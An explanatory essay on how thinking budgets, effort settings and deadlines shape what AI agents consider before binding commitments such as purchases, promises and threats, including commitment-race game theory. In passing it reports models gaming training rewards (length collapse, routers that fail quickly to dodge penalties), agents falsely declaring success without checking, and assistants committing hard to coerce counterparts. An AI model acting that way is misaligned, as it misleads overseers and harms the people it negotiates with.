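# How time pressure and thinking budgets affect what AI agents consider before binding commitments

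## Commitments, thinking tokens and the settings that limit them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it browse websites, send messages, fill in forms and pay for things. People and companies now use agents to buy, negotiate and make promises on their behalf. How much an agent thinks before it acts depends on its training, on settings that someone chose with cost or speed in mind, and often on a deadline.

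Suppose an agent buys furniture for a hotel group. A supplier's system offers it 400 chairs at $92 each, and the offer expires in 30 seconds. The agent can accept, make a counter-offer or let the offer lapse. Accepting commits the hotel group, which is the agent's principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts), to $36,800. In English and American contract law, a counter-offer normally ends the original offer, so an agent that makes one to gain time could lose the $92 price. The price may be low because the chairs fail a fire standard that hotels have to meet. The agent could learn this from the specification if it had time to work through it.

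### How tokens become seconds and money

The model inside an agent of this sort is usually a reasoning model. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines this as a model that outputs an intermediate, step-by-step reasoning trace before its answer, and warns readers not to expect it to reason literally as people do. Language models read and write in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while "thinking", before its visible answer or action. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per request, depending on the problem. Some come between actions, as when an agent thinks, looks up the supplier's rating, thinks about what it found and only then replies.

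A model generates its tokens one after another, so longer thinking takes longer. At 100 tokens a second, 3,000 reasoning tokens take 30 seconds, and the chair offer has expired before the agent has written a word of its reply. The real allowance is smaller still. Suppose the offer lasts $D$ seconds, network delays and lookups use up $d$ of them, the reply itself needs $a$ tokens and the model generates $v$ tokens a second. The agent can then afford at most

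$$n_{\max} = v\,(D - d) - a$$

reasoning tokens. With $D = 30$, $d = 5$, $v = 100$ and $a = 200$, that comes to 2,300. (These figures are illustrations; speeds vary a good deal from model to model.) At the same speed, the range that OpenAI gives runs from about three seconds for 300 tokens to five minutes for 30,000.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also charge for thinking. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although its customers cannot read them. A sample usage record in *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, has 312 thinking tokens out of 348 output tokens, or about nine-tenths of the output bill. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, 3,000 reasoning tokens cost six cents, far less than $36,800. But the operator, meaning the company that deploys the agent and chooses its settings, may handle 100,000 offers a day, which would bring the total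 to $6,000 a day. The operator gets that bill regularly, while the loss from a bad batch of chairs comes only now and then and may fall on someone else.

### Four kinds of binding commitment

A binding commitment is an act that limits what an agent or its principal can do later and that is expensive, difficult or impossible to undo. Most of what an agent does isn't binding, since it can run a search, draft an email or fill a shopping basket and then go no further. Some commitments bind more than others. An order that the hotel group can cancel free of charge until tomorrow hardly binds it today.

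A purchase or contract is the simplest kind of binding commitment. Once the agent agrees to buy the chairs, the group owes the money, and getting out means a cancellation fee, a dispute or a return at its own expense. Most of the facts that matter (price, quantity, specification, delivery date) already exist when the agent agrees, so more thinking can in principle catch most of the mistakes.

A promise concerns future conduct. If the agent tells the supplier that the group will order another 400 chairs in March, the group pays nothing yet, but it must either place the order or disappoint a supplier who has planned for it. The agent therefore has to consider the group's circumstances in March and whether it has any authority to commit its principal's budget for that month.

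A threat is different because the agent hopes never to carry it out. Suppose an agent tells a supplier, "Drop the price to $85 or we move our whole account to your competitor." If the supplier gives way, the agent's group loses nothing. If the supplier refuses, the group must either leave a supplier it may have wanted to keep or show that its threats are empty. Nearly all the thinking a threat needs is therefore about what happens if it fails, which is easy to leave out when time is short.

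The last kind of commitment is a rule the agent adopts for its own future conduct, such as never accepting an offer that expires in less than a minute. Unlike a bad purchase, a bad rule repeats its error in every case it covers, and a counterpart (the other party to the deal, human or AI) who learns of the rule can plan around it. Such a rule is a commitment only if something holds the agent to it. The rule is harder to take back if the agent has announced it to its counterparts or written it into the harness, the software that passes the model its information and carries out its actions.

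### Ceilings, floors and the sources of pressure

Limits on thinking can be ceilings or floors, which are easy to confuse because both specify an amount of thinking. A ceiling is a maximum, and the usual example is a thinking budget, a cap in tokens. A floor is the minimum thinking a model must do before it acts. In the strict sense, a deliberation floor is a minimum of pre-commitment deliberation (the reasoning an agent does about a binding commitment before making it) that no user, operator or deadline may lower.

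A floor on thinking tokens can prevent an agent from meeting a deadline, so whoever sets the floor also decides which offers the agent will let lapse. At 100 tokens a second, for example, a floor of 4,000 tokens takes 40 seconds, so the agent will miss every 30-second offer unless the counterpart grants more time.

Almost all of the current pressure is towards less thinking, and some of it starts in training. In the basic recipe Raschka describes for making a reasoning model, a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, did not score the reasoning trace itself. Under this recipe, a longer trace does not lower the reward. Developers who want shorter traces can add a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer reasoning. The model then learns a habit of brevity that no operator's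 setting fully controls.

Developers have commercial reasons to want agents to use fewer tokens. When OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026, it limited them to its expensive Pro subscription, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a reporter that the feature was compute-intensive. In December the company extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, crediting the models' better "token efficiency", which means doing the same work with fewer tokens. Every token saved lets the company serve more people, though better efficiency need not mean less thought before a purchase.

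Operators and users also apply pressure through settings. At its 2026 developer conference, Anthropic presented developers with a new decision about how much its Claude models should reason. The trade-offs it listed were between cost, latency and quality, and did not include reversibility.

Deadlines also limit thinking. The counterpart may set one, as the chair supplier did, or the harness may time out if a reply takes too long. A language model has no clock of its own, so it can allow for a deadline only if the harness passes it the time. Otherwise, it may keep thinking about an offer that has expired. Unlike training and settings, a deadline may be controlled by someone whose interests conflict with the principal's. A supplier with unsuitable chairs to sell, for example, has good reason to set a short deadline.

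### The controls in late 2026

The main control on current models is the effort setting, a named level that roughly guides how much a model thinks and does. Anthropic and OpenAI describe theirs in the documentation already mentioned, and Google does the same for its Gemini 3 series. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells access to Claude, and its *Adaptive thinking* lists which settings each Claude model accepts.

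| Provider | Named levels | Default | Can the operator switch thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high; medium on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes on Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, no on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; each model takes only some of them | varies; medium on GPT-6.1 Sol | No on GPT-6.2 Astra, which rejects "none" |
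| Google | minimal, low, medium, high; some models take fewer | medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash, high on 3.1 Pro, minimal on 3.5 Flash-Lite | No on Gemini 3.1 Pro; no complete off switch on Gemini 3 Flash or Flash-Lite |

These levels have largely replaced budgets in tokens. On older Claude models an operator could set a token budget, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still explains how. The budget must be at least 1,024 tokens, but it is a maximum, so the model may stop well before reaching it. Anthropic has deprecated the parameter on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a request contains it. These later models use adaptive thinking instead, in which the model determines for each request whether to think and for how long, and the effort setting influences that choice.

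Google made a similar change with Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes the new levels as a control on the maximum depth of the model's thinking. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the token budget on earlier models a soft limit, and Google's guide warns that a model may overshoot or undershoot it.

Each company offers one firm limit, a cap on total output. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that cap covers both thinking and the answer. OpenAI warns that a model may hit the cap while it is still reasoning, so that the customer pays for the tokens but receives no visible answer. If this happened to the hotel's agent, it would send no reply, and the offer would lapse without anyone having decided against it.

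None of these controls guarantees a minimum amount of thinking. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance" and states that it "doesn't guarantee a token count". OpenAI writes that its setting "guides" the model, and that at every level the model spends fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Some models don't allow thinking to be switched off, and Anthropic writes that Claude "always thinks" at its two highest effort levels. These come closest to a minimum, but neither fixes an amount, and the operator can still pick a lower level. At "low", according to Anthropic's table, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. It is slightly unclear whether Claude always thinks at the default level, "high". Anthropic writes "almost always", while AWS writes "always" in its table and "almost always" in the text above it.

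In one respect the move to adaptive thinking took something away. Under a fixed budget, Anthropic explains, Claude thinks on every request, whereas under adaptive thinking it may skip easy ones. What counts as easy is the complexity of the request, and complexity is a poor guide to what a mistake would cost. Accepting the chairs takes one word. Anthropic also suggests that a harness can add a phrase encouraging thought to planning steps and a phrase suppressing it to "routine confirmations". That is sensible advice for most software. In a purchase, though, the confirmation is the step that binds. (The same page warns that steering Claude towards less thinking may lower quality, and tells developers to measure the effect before relying on it.)

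Caching is a smaller obstacle for an operator who wants to run a conversation cheaply and raise the effort only at the moment of commitment. Providers store the part of a conversation that a model has already processed and charge less for reusing it. On Claude, changing the effort setting between requests invalidates part of that cache. In Anthropic's demonstration, a switch from "high" to "medium" on the third request forced the system to store 3,546 tokens again, and Anthropic advises developers to keep one level throughout a conversation. Operators can avoid the problem by adding a sentence to the latest message asking the model to think hard, or by using a trial feature that AWS offers on the newest Claude models for changing effort partway through a conversation. However, nothing requires operators to ask for more thought before a commitment, and the model may still give the request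 less thought than they hoped.

### Agents that can already spend and promise

OpenAI's AI agents, called Dots, can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company launched on 13 November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) promises a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with something like a fingerprint. Steele adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. For other actions, users define what their Dots may do alone, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

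Meta's agent, Muse, has similar capabilities. It can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments, according to *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026). *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that users can also have Muse "negotiate on their behalf". When Muse reached Britain in November, *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026) reported that each purchase needs its own approval, even when the user has connected the shop and saved a card.

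So for now, these agents need a person's approval to pay. That covers purchases better than other kinds of commitment. An agent negotiating the sale of a car may promise a delivery date or threaten to walk away several messages before there is any payment to approve. Approval also takes time. If an offer lasts 30 seconds, the person has to pick up the phone, read the terms and give a fingerprint in the time left after the agent finishes thinking.

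There are four main views on the pressure on agents to think less. One is that most of the thinking is waste, so a well-trained agent can drop it and commit just as well. Another is that committing first wins because the other side then has to adapt, though this may lead to a commitment race, in which everyone commits too soon. A third is that certain commitments need a fixed minimum of deliberation, which no deadline or cost setting should be able to reduce. The fourth is that protection should come from outside the agent's reasoning, through measures such as spending limits, human approval and the right to cancel.

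## The case for shorter reasoning

On the efficiency view, most of an agent's thinking makes no difference to what it decides. Nobody disputes that thinking has drawbacks. A person waiting for an agent to book a train gains nothing when it checks the date for the fifth time. A decent guess before an offer lapses is worth more than a perfect answer afterwards. An agent can also spend time reasoning about something it could look up. The hotel group's agent could use 2,000 tokens considering whether the chairs meet the fire standard when the specification would settle it. If the efficiency view is right, making agents think longer before they commit would mostly add delay, and an operator who picks a low effort setting does the principal little harm.

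### Thirteen solutions to two plus three

The case for shorter reasoning goes back to late 2024, soon after OpenAI's o1 had made reasoning models popular. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models to add 2 and 3. The reasoning models gave the same answer as conventional ones but used about 20 times as many tokens on average (1,953% more). One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, had the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the sum 13 times in a single reply with digressions into binary and Roman numerals.

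Chen and colleagues used the word overthinking, which now covers any reasoning that adds cost or delay without improving the result, or that makes it worse. They divided models' replies to school and competition mathematics problems into separate solutions, each a stretch of text that arrives at an answer. When a reply contained the right answer, its first solution was right more than 92% of the time. Later solutions often repeated earlier ones, and the models produced more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

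That leaves up to 8% of cases in which the first solution was wrong and a later one was right. Chen and colleagues could tell which attempts were surplus because they had the answer key, which a model doesn't have while it is working on a problem. Their efficiency measure counts everything after the first correct answer as waste, including a check that would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

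In a blunter test, reported in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) stopped a 7-billion-parameter model partway through its reasoning on competition problems and told it to answer at once. The model kept over 90% of its originally correct answers when given the first three-quarters of its reasoning, about 75% when given half, and nearly 50% when given a quarter. Some wrong answers also became right. Han and colleagues conclude that models gather most of what they need early on. The mildest cut fits that conclusion fairly well, though it may still have lost almost a tenth of the correct answers. Removing the second half of the reasoning lost about a quarter of them, so that half is hard to call redundant.

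Other work also supports shorter reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites evidence that a model's reflection on its own answer mostly confirms the answer and rarely changes it. On simple questions, according to *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), turning thinking on mainly helps models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Newer models still waste effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that the highest effort setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that every setting solved.

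### Agents that think instead of acting

Unlike a model doing a sum, an agent can usually look up what it doesn't know. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that failed to do so. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to repair, and analysed 4,018 trajectories, the full records of what each agent did and how the software responded. (The paper's results section gives 3,908.) They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, which is narrower than reasoning at length.

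They describe three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", the agent writes ever longer plans and carries out little of them. In "rogue actions", it takes several actions in a row without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In "premature disengagement", it gives up or declares success based on a prediction it hasn't checked. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, read each trajectory and scored it from 0 to 10, where 10 meant complete detachment from feedback. The judge did not know whether the repair had succeeded. As a check, four experts scored 20 trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated closely with the judge's.

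Models with higher scores repaired fewer faults. Each extra point was associated with a drop in the share repaired of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and about 16 for other models. This is a correlation, and the cause may partly run the other way, because an agent that is already stuck can do little except plan. Cuadron and colleagues suspect something similar in small models, which seem to fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures.

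Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 two or three times at low effort, rather than once at high effort, and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score.

| Runs of o1 | Faults repaired | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best of two at low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best of three at low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Two low-effort runs came within two points of one high-effort run at 43% lower cost. This is good evidence that operators can get nearly the same quality for less money, but weak evidence that less reasoning is better, because a single high-effort run still beat a single low-effort run by 8 points. The low-effort runs also used fewer reasoning tokens but scored slightly higher for overthinking, the behaviour the study warns about (2.77 against 2.43). Changing the interface had a larger effect than changing the effort level.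 When o1 at high effort could request actions in a structured format that the harness reads directly, it repaired 47.7% of the faults and its overthinking score fell to 1.05, although the same change helped much less on another benchmark.

Best-of-two also requires that the agent can discard a run. It can discard a software repair in a test environment without consequence. A purchasing agent can draft two decisions before it accepts an offer, but it can't negotiate twice with the same supplier and keep the better deal.

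A later paper on agents, *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), reports that an agent running on small models often reasoned too much on some tasks and too little on others. On GAIA, a test of questions that call for tools and several steps, the best of these models got 12.12% right, and the others scored lower even when they reasoned longer. Such an agent needs to match the length of its reasoning to the task more than it needs to reason less on average.

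### How a length penalty works

Developers who want to train a model to be brief usually add a length penalty to the basic score of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. A correct answer of $l$ tokens earns $1 - \gamma l$, and a wrong answer earns 0. Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the penalty per token, as a fraction of the full score for a correct answer.

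A model that thinks for $l$ tokens and is right with probability $p(l)$ can therefore expect a reward of

$$p(l)\,(1 - \gamma l).$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.0001$ and that the model is right 97% of the time with 500 tokens and 99% of the time with 3,000. (These accuracies are invented.) The average reward is $0.97 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.9215$ for short replies and $0.99 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.693$ for long ones. During training, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm makes the replies with above-average rewards for that group more likely. Short replies get much higher rewards here, so the model shifts towards them and loses 2 percentage points of accuracy.

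The price at which the two styles would tie comes from setting the rewards equal:

$$0.97\,(1 - 500\gamma) = 0.99\,(1 - 3000\gamma)$$

$$2485\,\gamma = 0.02, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.000008.$$

Training favours the longer style when the length penalty is below the break-even level, and the shorter style when it is above. The penalty in the example is about 12 times too high to preserve the extra accuracy. The developer can't tell this from the formula alone, because the break-even level depends on how much the extra thinking helps, which varies by question.

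### When the penalty destroys the reasoning

With penalties like this, a model's reward can keep rising while its reasoning disappears. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this worst outcome "length collapse". With one common penalty, Llama3.1-8B's replies shrank from an average of 697 tokens to 9, and its accuracy fell from 15.9% to 9.5%. Another model that Wang and colleagues trained was asked for all solutions to an inequality and gave only the final answer. The answer was right, which they attribute to rote memorisation. They also describe "training collapse", in which length and reward fall together.

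They blame rewards that simply add a length term to the correctness score. A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose every reply, right or wrong, loses 0.0001 per token, which is simpler than the penalty Wang and colleagues tested. The 697-token replies then average $0.159 - 0.070 = 0.089$ and the 9-token replies $0.095 - 0.001 = 0.094$, so abandoning the reasoning brings a slightly higher reward. If only correct replies are penalized for length, as in Peng's formula, the long replies still score clearly higher, at 0.148 against 0.095.

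*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same thing in an applied system, a model that generates queries. It compares several reward designs from one starting point. Training for quality alone raised query quality from 65.5% to 73.2%. With a length penalty that applied whether or not the query was good, quality early in training was 72.8%, with a median of 6 reasoning tokens, down from 52. As training continued, the share of replies with any explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, quality ended below where it had started, and the rate of hard failures rose from 8.5% to 10.5%.

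Penalizing length only in correct replies does not fully solve the problem. When Peng and colleagues trained a small model with a simple penalty of this kind, its replies to grade-school problems shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. At the penalty rate assumed above, the model's score under the formula would still rise from 0.721 to 0.755.

Peng and colleagues trace the damage to two faults. The first is how the algorithm compares each reply with the group. Say the model tries a hard question eight times and gets it right twice, both times in 3,000 tokens. Wrong answers score zero, which lowers the average, so the algorithm in effect compares each correct reply with a length of 750 tokens (two-eighths of 3,000). Each correct reply loses 0.225 for being too long, although both are the same length. Had all eight replies been right at that length, none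 would have lost anything. The second fault is that a fixed penalty is too harsh for hard questions, which need long reasoning, and too lenient for easy ones. The results only partly support this second diagnosis, since the plain penalty reduced accuracy more on the grade-school problems (by almost 10 points) than on the hardest competition problems (by under 4).

### Repairs of 2025 and 2026

Most fixes make the penalty depend on something besides total length. Peng and colleagues compare correct replies only with other correct replies, and multiply the penalty by the share of attempts that succeeded, so it nearly disappears on questions the model usually fails. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a similar scheme that also applies the full penalty to any reply that reaches the maximum length without finishing. Otherwise a model could use up its whole allowance on hard questions without penalty.

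Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, go inside the reasoning. They cut it into steps and measure, after each one, how probable the model now finds the correct answer. Most steps hardly move that probability, and only 4% produce a large jump. When a correct reply is longer than the typical correct reply to the same question, it incurs a penalty, and the steps that contributed least bear most of it. (DeepSeek had tried to use intermediate reasoning in training R1, as Raschka recounts, and dropped the attempt because it did not help.)

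In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) penalise the number of segments in a model's reasoning, with a heavier penalty for short ones. They had found that failed attempts contain more short segments than successful ones, and that penalising tokens can make a model split its reasoning into many short segments. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to score how concise a solution is, and they count that score only when the answer is right.

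Another approach is to train the model to match a length the user requests, such as 3,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tested one such method, L1, alongside their own.

| Approach | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled to difficulty (Peng and colleagues) | 4,522 → 3,095 | 72.5% → 72.2% |
| Penalty by step (Li and colleagues) | 8,283 → 4,072 | 64.2% → 66.8% |
| Penalty by segment (Song and colleagues) | 3,643 → 3,427 | 64.9% → 64.6% |
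| Conciseness judge (Wang and colleagues) | 745 → 597 | 39.3% → 42.5% |
| Stated length, L1 (tested by Li and colleagues) | 8,283 → 3,256 | 64.2% → 59.0% |

The rows use different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods. The starting point is the original model for Peng and Li, and the same model after ordinary training without a penalty for Song and Wang. The stepwise result is the best evidence for the efficiency view, because token use fell by half while accuracy rose. Li and colleagues saw larger improvements with a smaller model, whose token use fell by 64.3% while its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The segment penalty reduced token use by only 6%. Stated lengths reduced accuracy the most, and the loss was worst on some of the hardest problems, where L1 lowered the model's accuracy from 37.5% to 28.7%.

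*Ares* (2026) describes a similar fix for agents. A small router picks low, medium or high effort for each step of a task, with a penalty of 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 respectively. The penalties apply only when the task succeeds. If they also applied to failures, the router could learn to choose low effort on difficult tasks and fail quickly, because that would minimize its penalty.

### From length penalties to effort settings

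To state a suitable reasoning length, someone has to know beforehand how hard the question is. *E1* raises this objection and instead trains the model to follow a relative level of effort, so that at full effort it still reasons longer about harder questions. Commercial effort settings are also relative, and two developers have described how they train their models to follow them.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes putting a number for the requested effort into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The length penalty shrinks exponentially as that number rises, and each effort level that customers can choose corresponds to a particular number. Reflection, another developer of open-weight models, also gives its model an explicit effort value but uses a linear penalty, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

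The worked example shows why this produces two styles in one model. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the 500-token style scores higher. At 0.000005, which is below the break-even point, the 3,000-token style scores 0.975 and the 500-token style scores 0.968. If the higher penalty always comes with a low effort number and the lower penalty with a high one, the model learns to associate each number with a style.

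When a model is running, its effort setting can be just a line of text. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, receives the words "Reasoning: low" in its system prompt and has been trained to respond to them. He adds that changing the effort invalidates the cache because it alters text near the start of the conversation.

An operator who chooses "low" therefore gets a model that has learned to use tokens sparingly. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) warn that a shorter trace may only show that the model stopped sooner, not that it reasoned more efficiently. They test this by comparing long and short runs on the same question at matched points in the reasoning, including runs at the trained effort settings of gpt-oss.

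### Errors that cost more than a mark

Most of these training experiments use mathematics, where a program can check the answer and every wrong answer scores 0, whether it is an arithmetic slip or nonsense. Apart from any effect compressed reasoning may have on a model's safety, this setup poorly represents binding commitments.

Suppose that the answers in the worked example are purchases the hotel group cannot undo. What follows is an inference from invented accuracies, not a measured result. If a bad purchase costs $K$ times what a good one is worth, the expected value becomes

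$$p(l)\,(1 - \gamma l) - (1 - p(l))\,K.$$

With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the short style is worth $0.9215 - 0.03K$ and the long style $0.693 - 0.01K$, where $K$ is the loss from a mistake. The two are equal when $K$ is about 11.4. Above that, the agent should think for longer, but the training reward doesn't include $K$, so it favours the short style however large the loss is.

At the earlier assumed price of $20 per million tokens, an operator handling 100,000 offers a day saves $5,000 a day by using the short style but makes 2,000 more mistakes. The short style saves money overall only if the average extra mistake costs less than $2.50. If each one costs the hotel group $500 in return freight, the losses come to $1 million a day.

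This calculation assumes that the extra 2,500 tokens raise accuracy by 2 points. On many routine purchases they may not raise it at all, and the efficiency view is right about those purchases. The tokens must also fit the deadline. The chair offer left time for about 2,300 reasoning tokens, so the agent must either decide in haste or let the offer lapse.

The reward also favors guessing over lapsing. An agent that declines to commit because it can't tell whether the chairs are suitable earns 0, the same as one that buys the wrong chairs. A guess with any chance of being right earns more on average, so training only on this reward gives a model no incentive to decline.

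Scaling the penalty to difficulty doesn't help, because these methods measure difficulty by how often the model fails. If an agent gets 97% of its purchases right, its questions would count as easy and the penalty would apply almost in full, even if the other 3% are ruinous and most need protection from it.

Developers could include $K$ in the reward and penalise bad commitments heavily, but they would need training tasks in which a program can recognise a bad commitment and estimate its cost. This is feasible for a purchase with a written specification, such as a fire standard for chairs. It is much harder for a promise to order another 400 chairs in March, because the promise may look sensible until then.

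## The case for committing early

According to the efficiency view, extra thinking often has no benefit. The strategic case for speed is that extra thinking can even leave an agent worse off, including when it costs nothing and every conclusion is correct. While the agent thinks, its counterpart may commit, leaving the agent to choose from the remaining options. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) cites an early version of this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can benefit from committing irreversibly to a course of action.

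### Chicken over a delivery date

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash.

Suppose the hotel group's agent and a supplier's agent have agreed on everything about the 400 chairs except the delivery date. The hotel wants Monday and the supplier wants Friday. If both yield, they settle on Wednesday, which is worth 3 to each side. If only one holds firm, it gets its own date, worth 4, and the other side gets 1. If both hold firm, there is no sale and each gets 0. The hotel's payoff comes first in each cell.

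| | Supplier yields | Supplier holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotel yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Hotel holds firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the hotel's agent commits to Monday and the supplier's agent sees this before choosing, the supplier's agent can get 1 by accepting Monday or 0 by refusing. It accepts, and the hotel gets 4. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that the second player in such a game always observes the commitment. Without that assumption, the advantage of committing first disappears. If both agents lock in different dates at the same moment and read each other's messages a second later, both get 0.

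An agent that can't see what the other has done has to guess. Let $q$ be the probability that the counterpart holds firm. Holding firm is then worth $4(1-q)$ on average, and yielding is worth $3(1-q) + q = 3 - 2q$. Holding firm is better when

$$4 - 4q > 3 - 2q, \qquad \text{that is, when } q < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So a blind commitment is a bet that the counterpart will probably yield. Two agents that both make this bet both lose it.

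The agents would do better to deliberate together. Wednesday is worth 6 in total, a one-sided win is worth 5, and a deadlock is worth nothing. Even if the agents never deadlock and each is first half the time, racing earns each of them an average of 2.5, less than the 3 each would get from Wednesday. If they deadlock one time in five, the average falls to 2. But deliberation alone won't get them to Wednesday, because an agent that expects the other to yield still gains by holding firm. They need a way to bind themselves to Wednesday at the same time, such as signing a single contract.

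If two agents each want to commit first, they may keep shortening the time they spend thinking. Suppose a hotel's agent and a supplier's agent both intend to think for 30 seconds. The hotel's agent can get in first by committing after 29 seconds, the supplier's agent can beat that by committing after 28, and so on, until both commit immediately, having learned nothing.

### Kokotajlo's commitment races

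In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out the general form of this problem. He writes about "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. They ignore history, including whether their present options are bad because someone mistreated them earlier.

Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. He accepts that reputation usually limits this behavior, since an agent that gives in to one bully can expect threats from others. He is concerned about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for that to work. In those cases, whichever agent commits first can largely control what the other does.

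Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, rather than on clock time. If a supplier commits at nine o'clock to Friday, and a hotel agent that hasn't heard about this commits at noon to Monday, the supplier gains no advantage from having committed earlier.

Each agent therefore has a reason to learn more before it commits, but also a reason to commit without waiting. Kokotajlo claims that the second reason pushes agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass a growing pot of money to the other player or take the larger share and end the game. Both gain if the pot grows, but each wants to take the larger share just before the other does, and in the textbook solution the first player takes it immediately.

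In his example of a disaster, two AIs of roughly human ability each resolve early on to punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war.

Two reasonable standards for dividing a resource can conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 million of computing time, and agent B can use at most $5 million of it. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $5 million each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is $10 million for A and $5 million for B, so A receives $6.67 million and B $3.33 million. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, their demands add up to $11.67 million. Neither can back down, even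 though each is demanding only its fair share by its own standard.

People rarely end up in such fights, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo expects this to be easier for an AI that can alter its own code. He described his claims as strong but "weakly held", and he was not certain that the problem was big, although in 2020 he added that he considered it among the most important things to think about.

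### How knowing more can weaken a bargainer

If a commitment works only on a counterpart that learns of it, an agent that pays attention is an easier target. Suppose the supplier's agent knows that the hotel's agent reads every message and then chooses its best response. The supplier's agent can then safely earn 4 by committing to Friday. If the hotel's agent were known to ignore messages until it had fixed its own date, committing to Friday would be a gamble, because the commitment could not influence the hotel's choice.

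Predicting what a counterpart will do has much the same effect as seeing it happen. Suppose the hotel's agent spends 2,000 tokens on the supplier's incentives and concludes that the supplier will never move from Friday. The agent's best choice is then to yield. A supplier that foresaw this reasoning had a strong incentive to become one that never moves. The hotel's agent loses because the supplier expected it to become informed and acted on that expectation, not because information is harmful in itself.

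Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is worst where agents can observe or simulate one another's reasoning, because they then can't bluff and any further thinking could weaken their position. If the hotel's agent runs on a model that anyone can use, the supplier can already simulate it crudely by giving the same model a firm demand a few hundred times and counting how often it gives in.

### Assistants that commit fastest

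Hughes, Keeling and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several Google DeepMind researchers, apply the argument to ordinary products in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They imagine that Rita, who loves Japanese food, and Robert, who prefers Italian, have assistants that must agree on a restaurant. If Rita's assistant books the sushi restaurant a split second sooner and insists on it, Rita gets what she wanted. They conclude that the most successful assistants, from the user's point of view, will be those that commit "the fastest and the hardest".

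This leaves Robert with fewer options. He may feel coerced and come to trust Rita less, perhaps without either of them realising that the assistant is to blame. Hughes and colleagues consider this a small harm between friends, but a serious one if Rita and Robert are elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care. The researchers also expect providers to compete over how well their assistants can commit.

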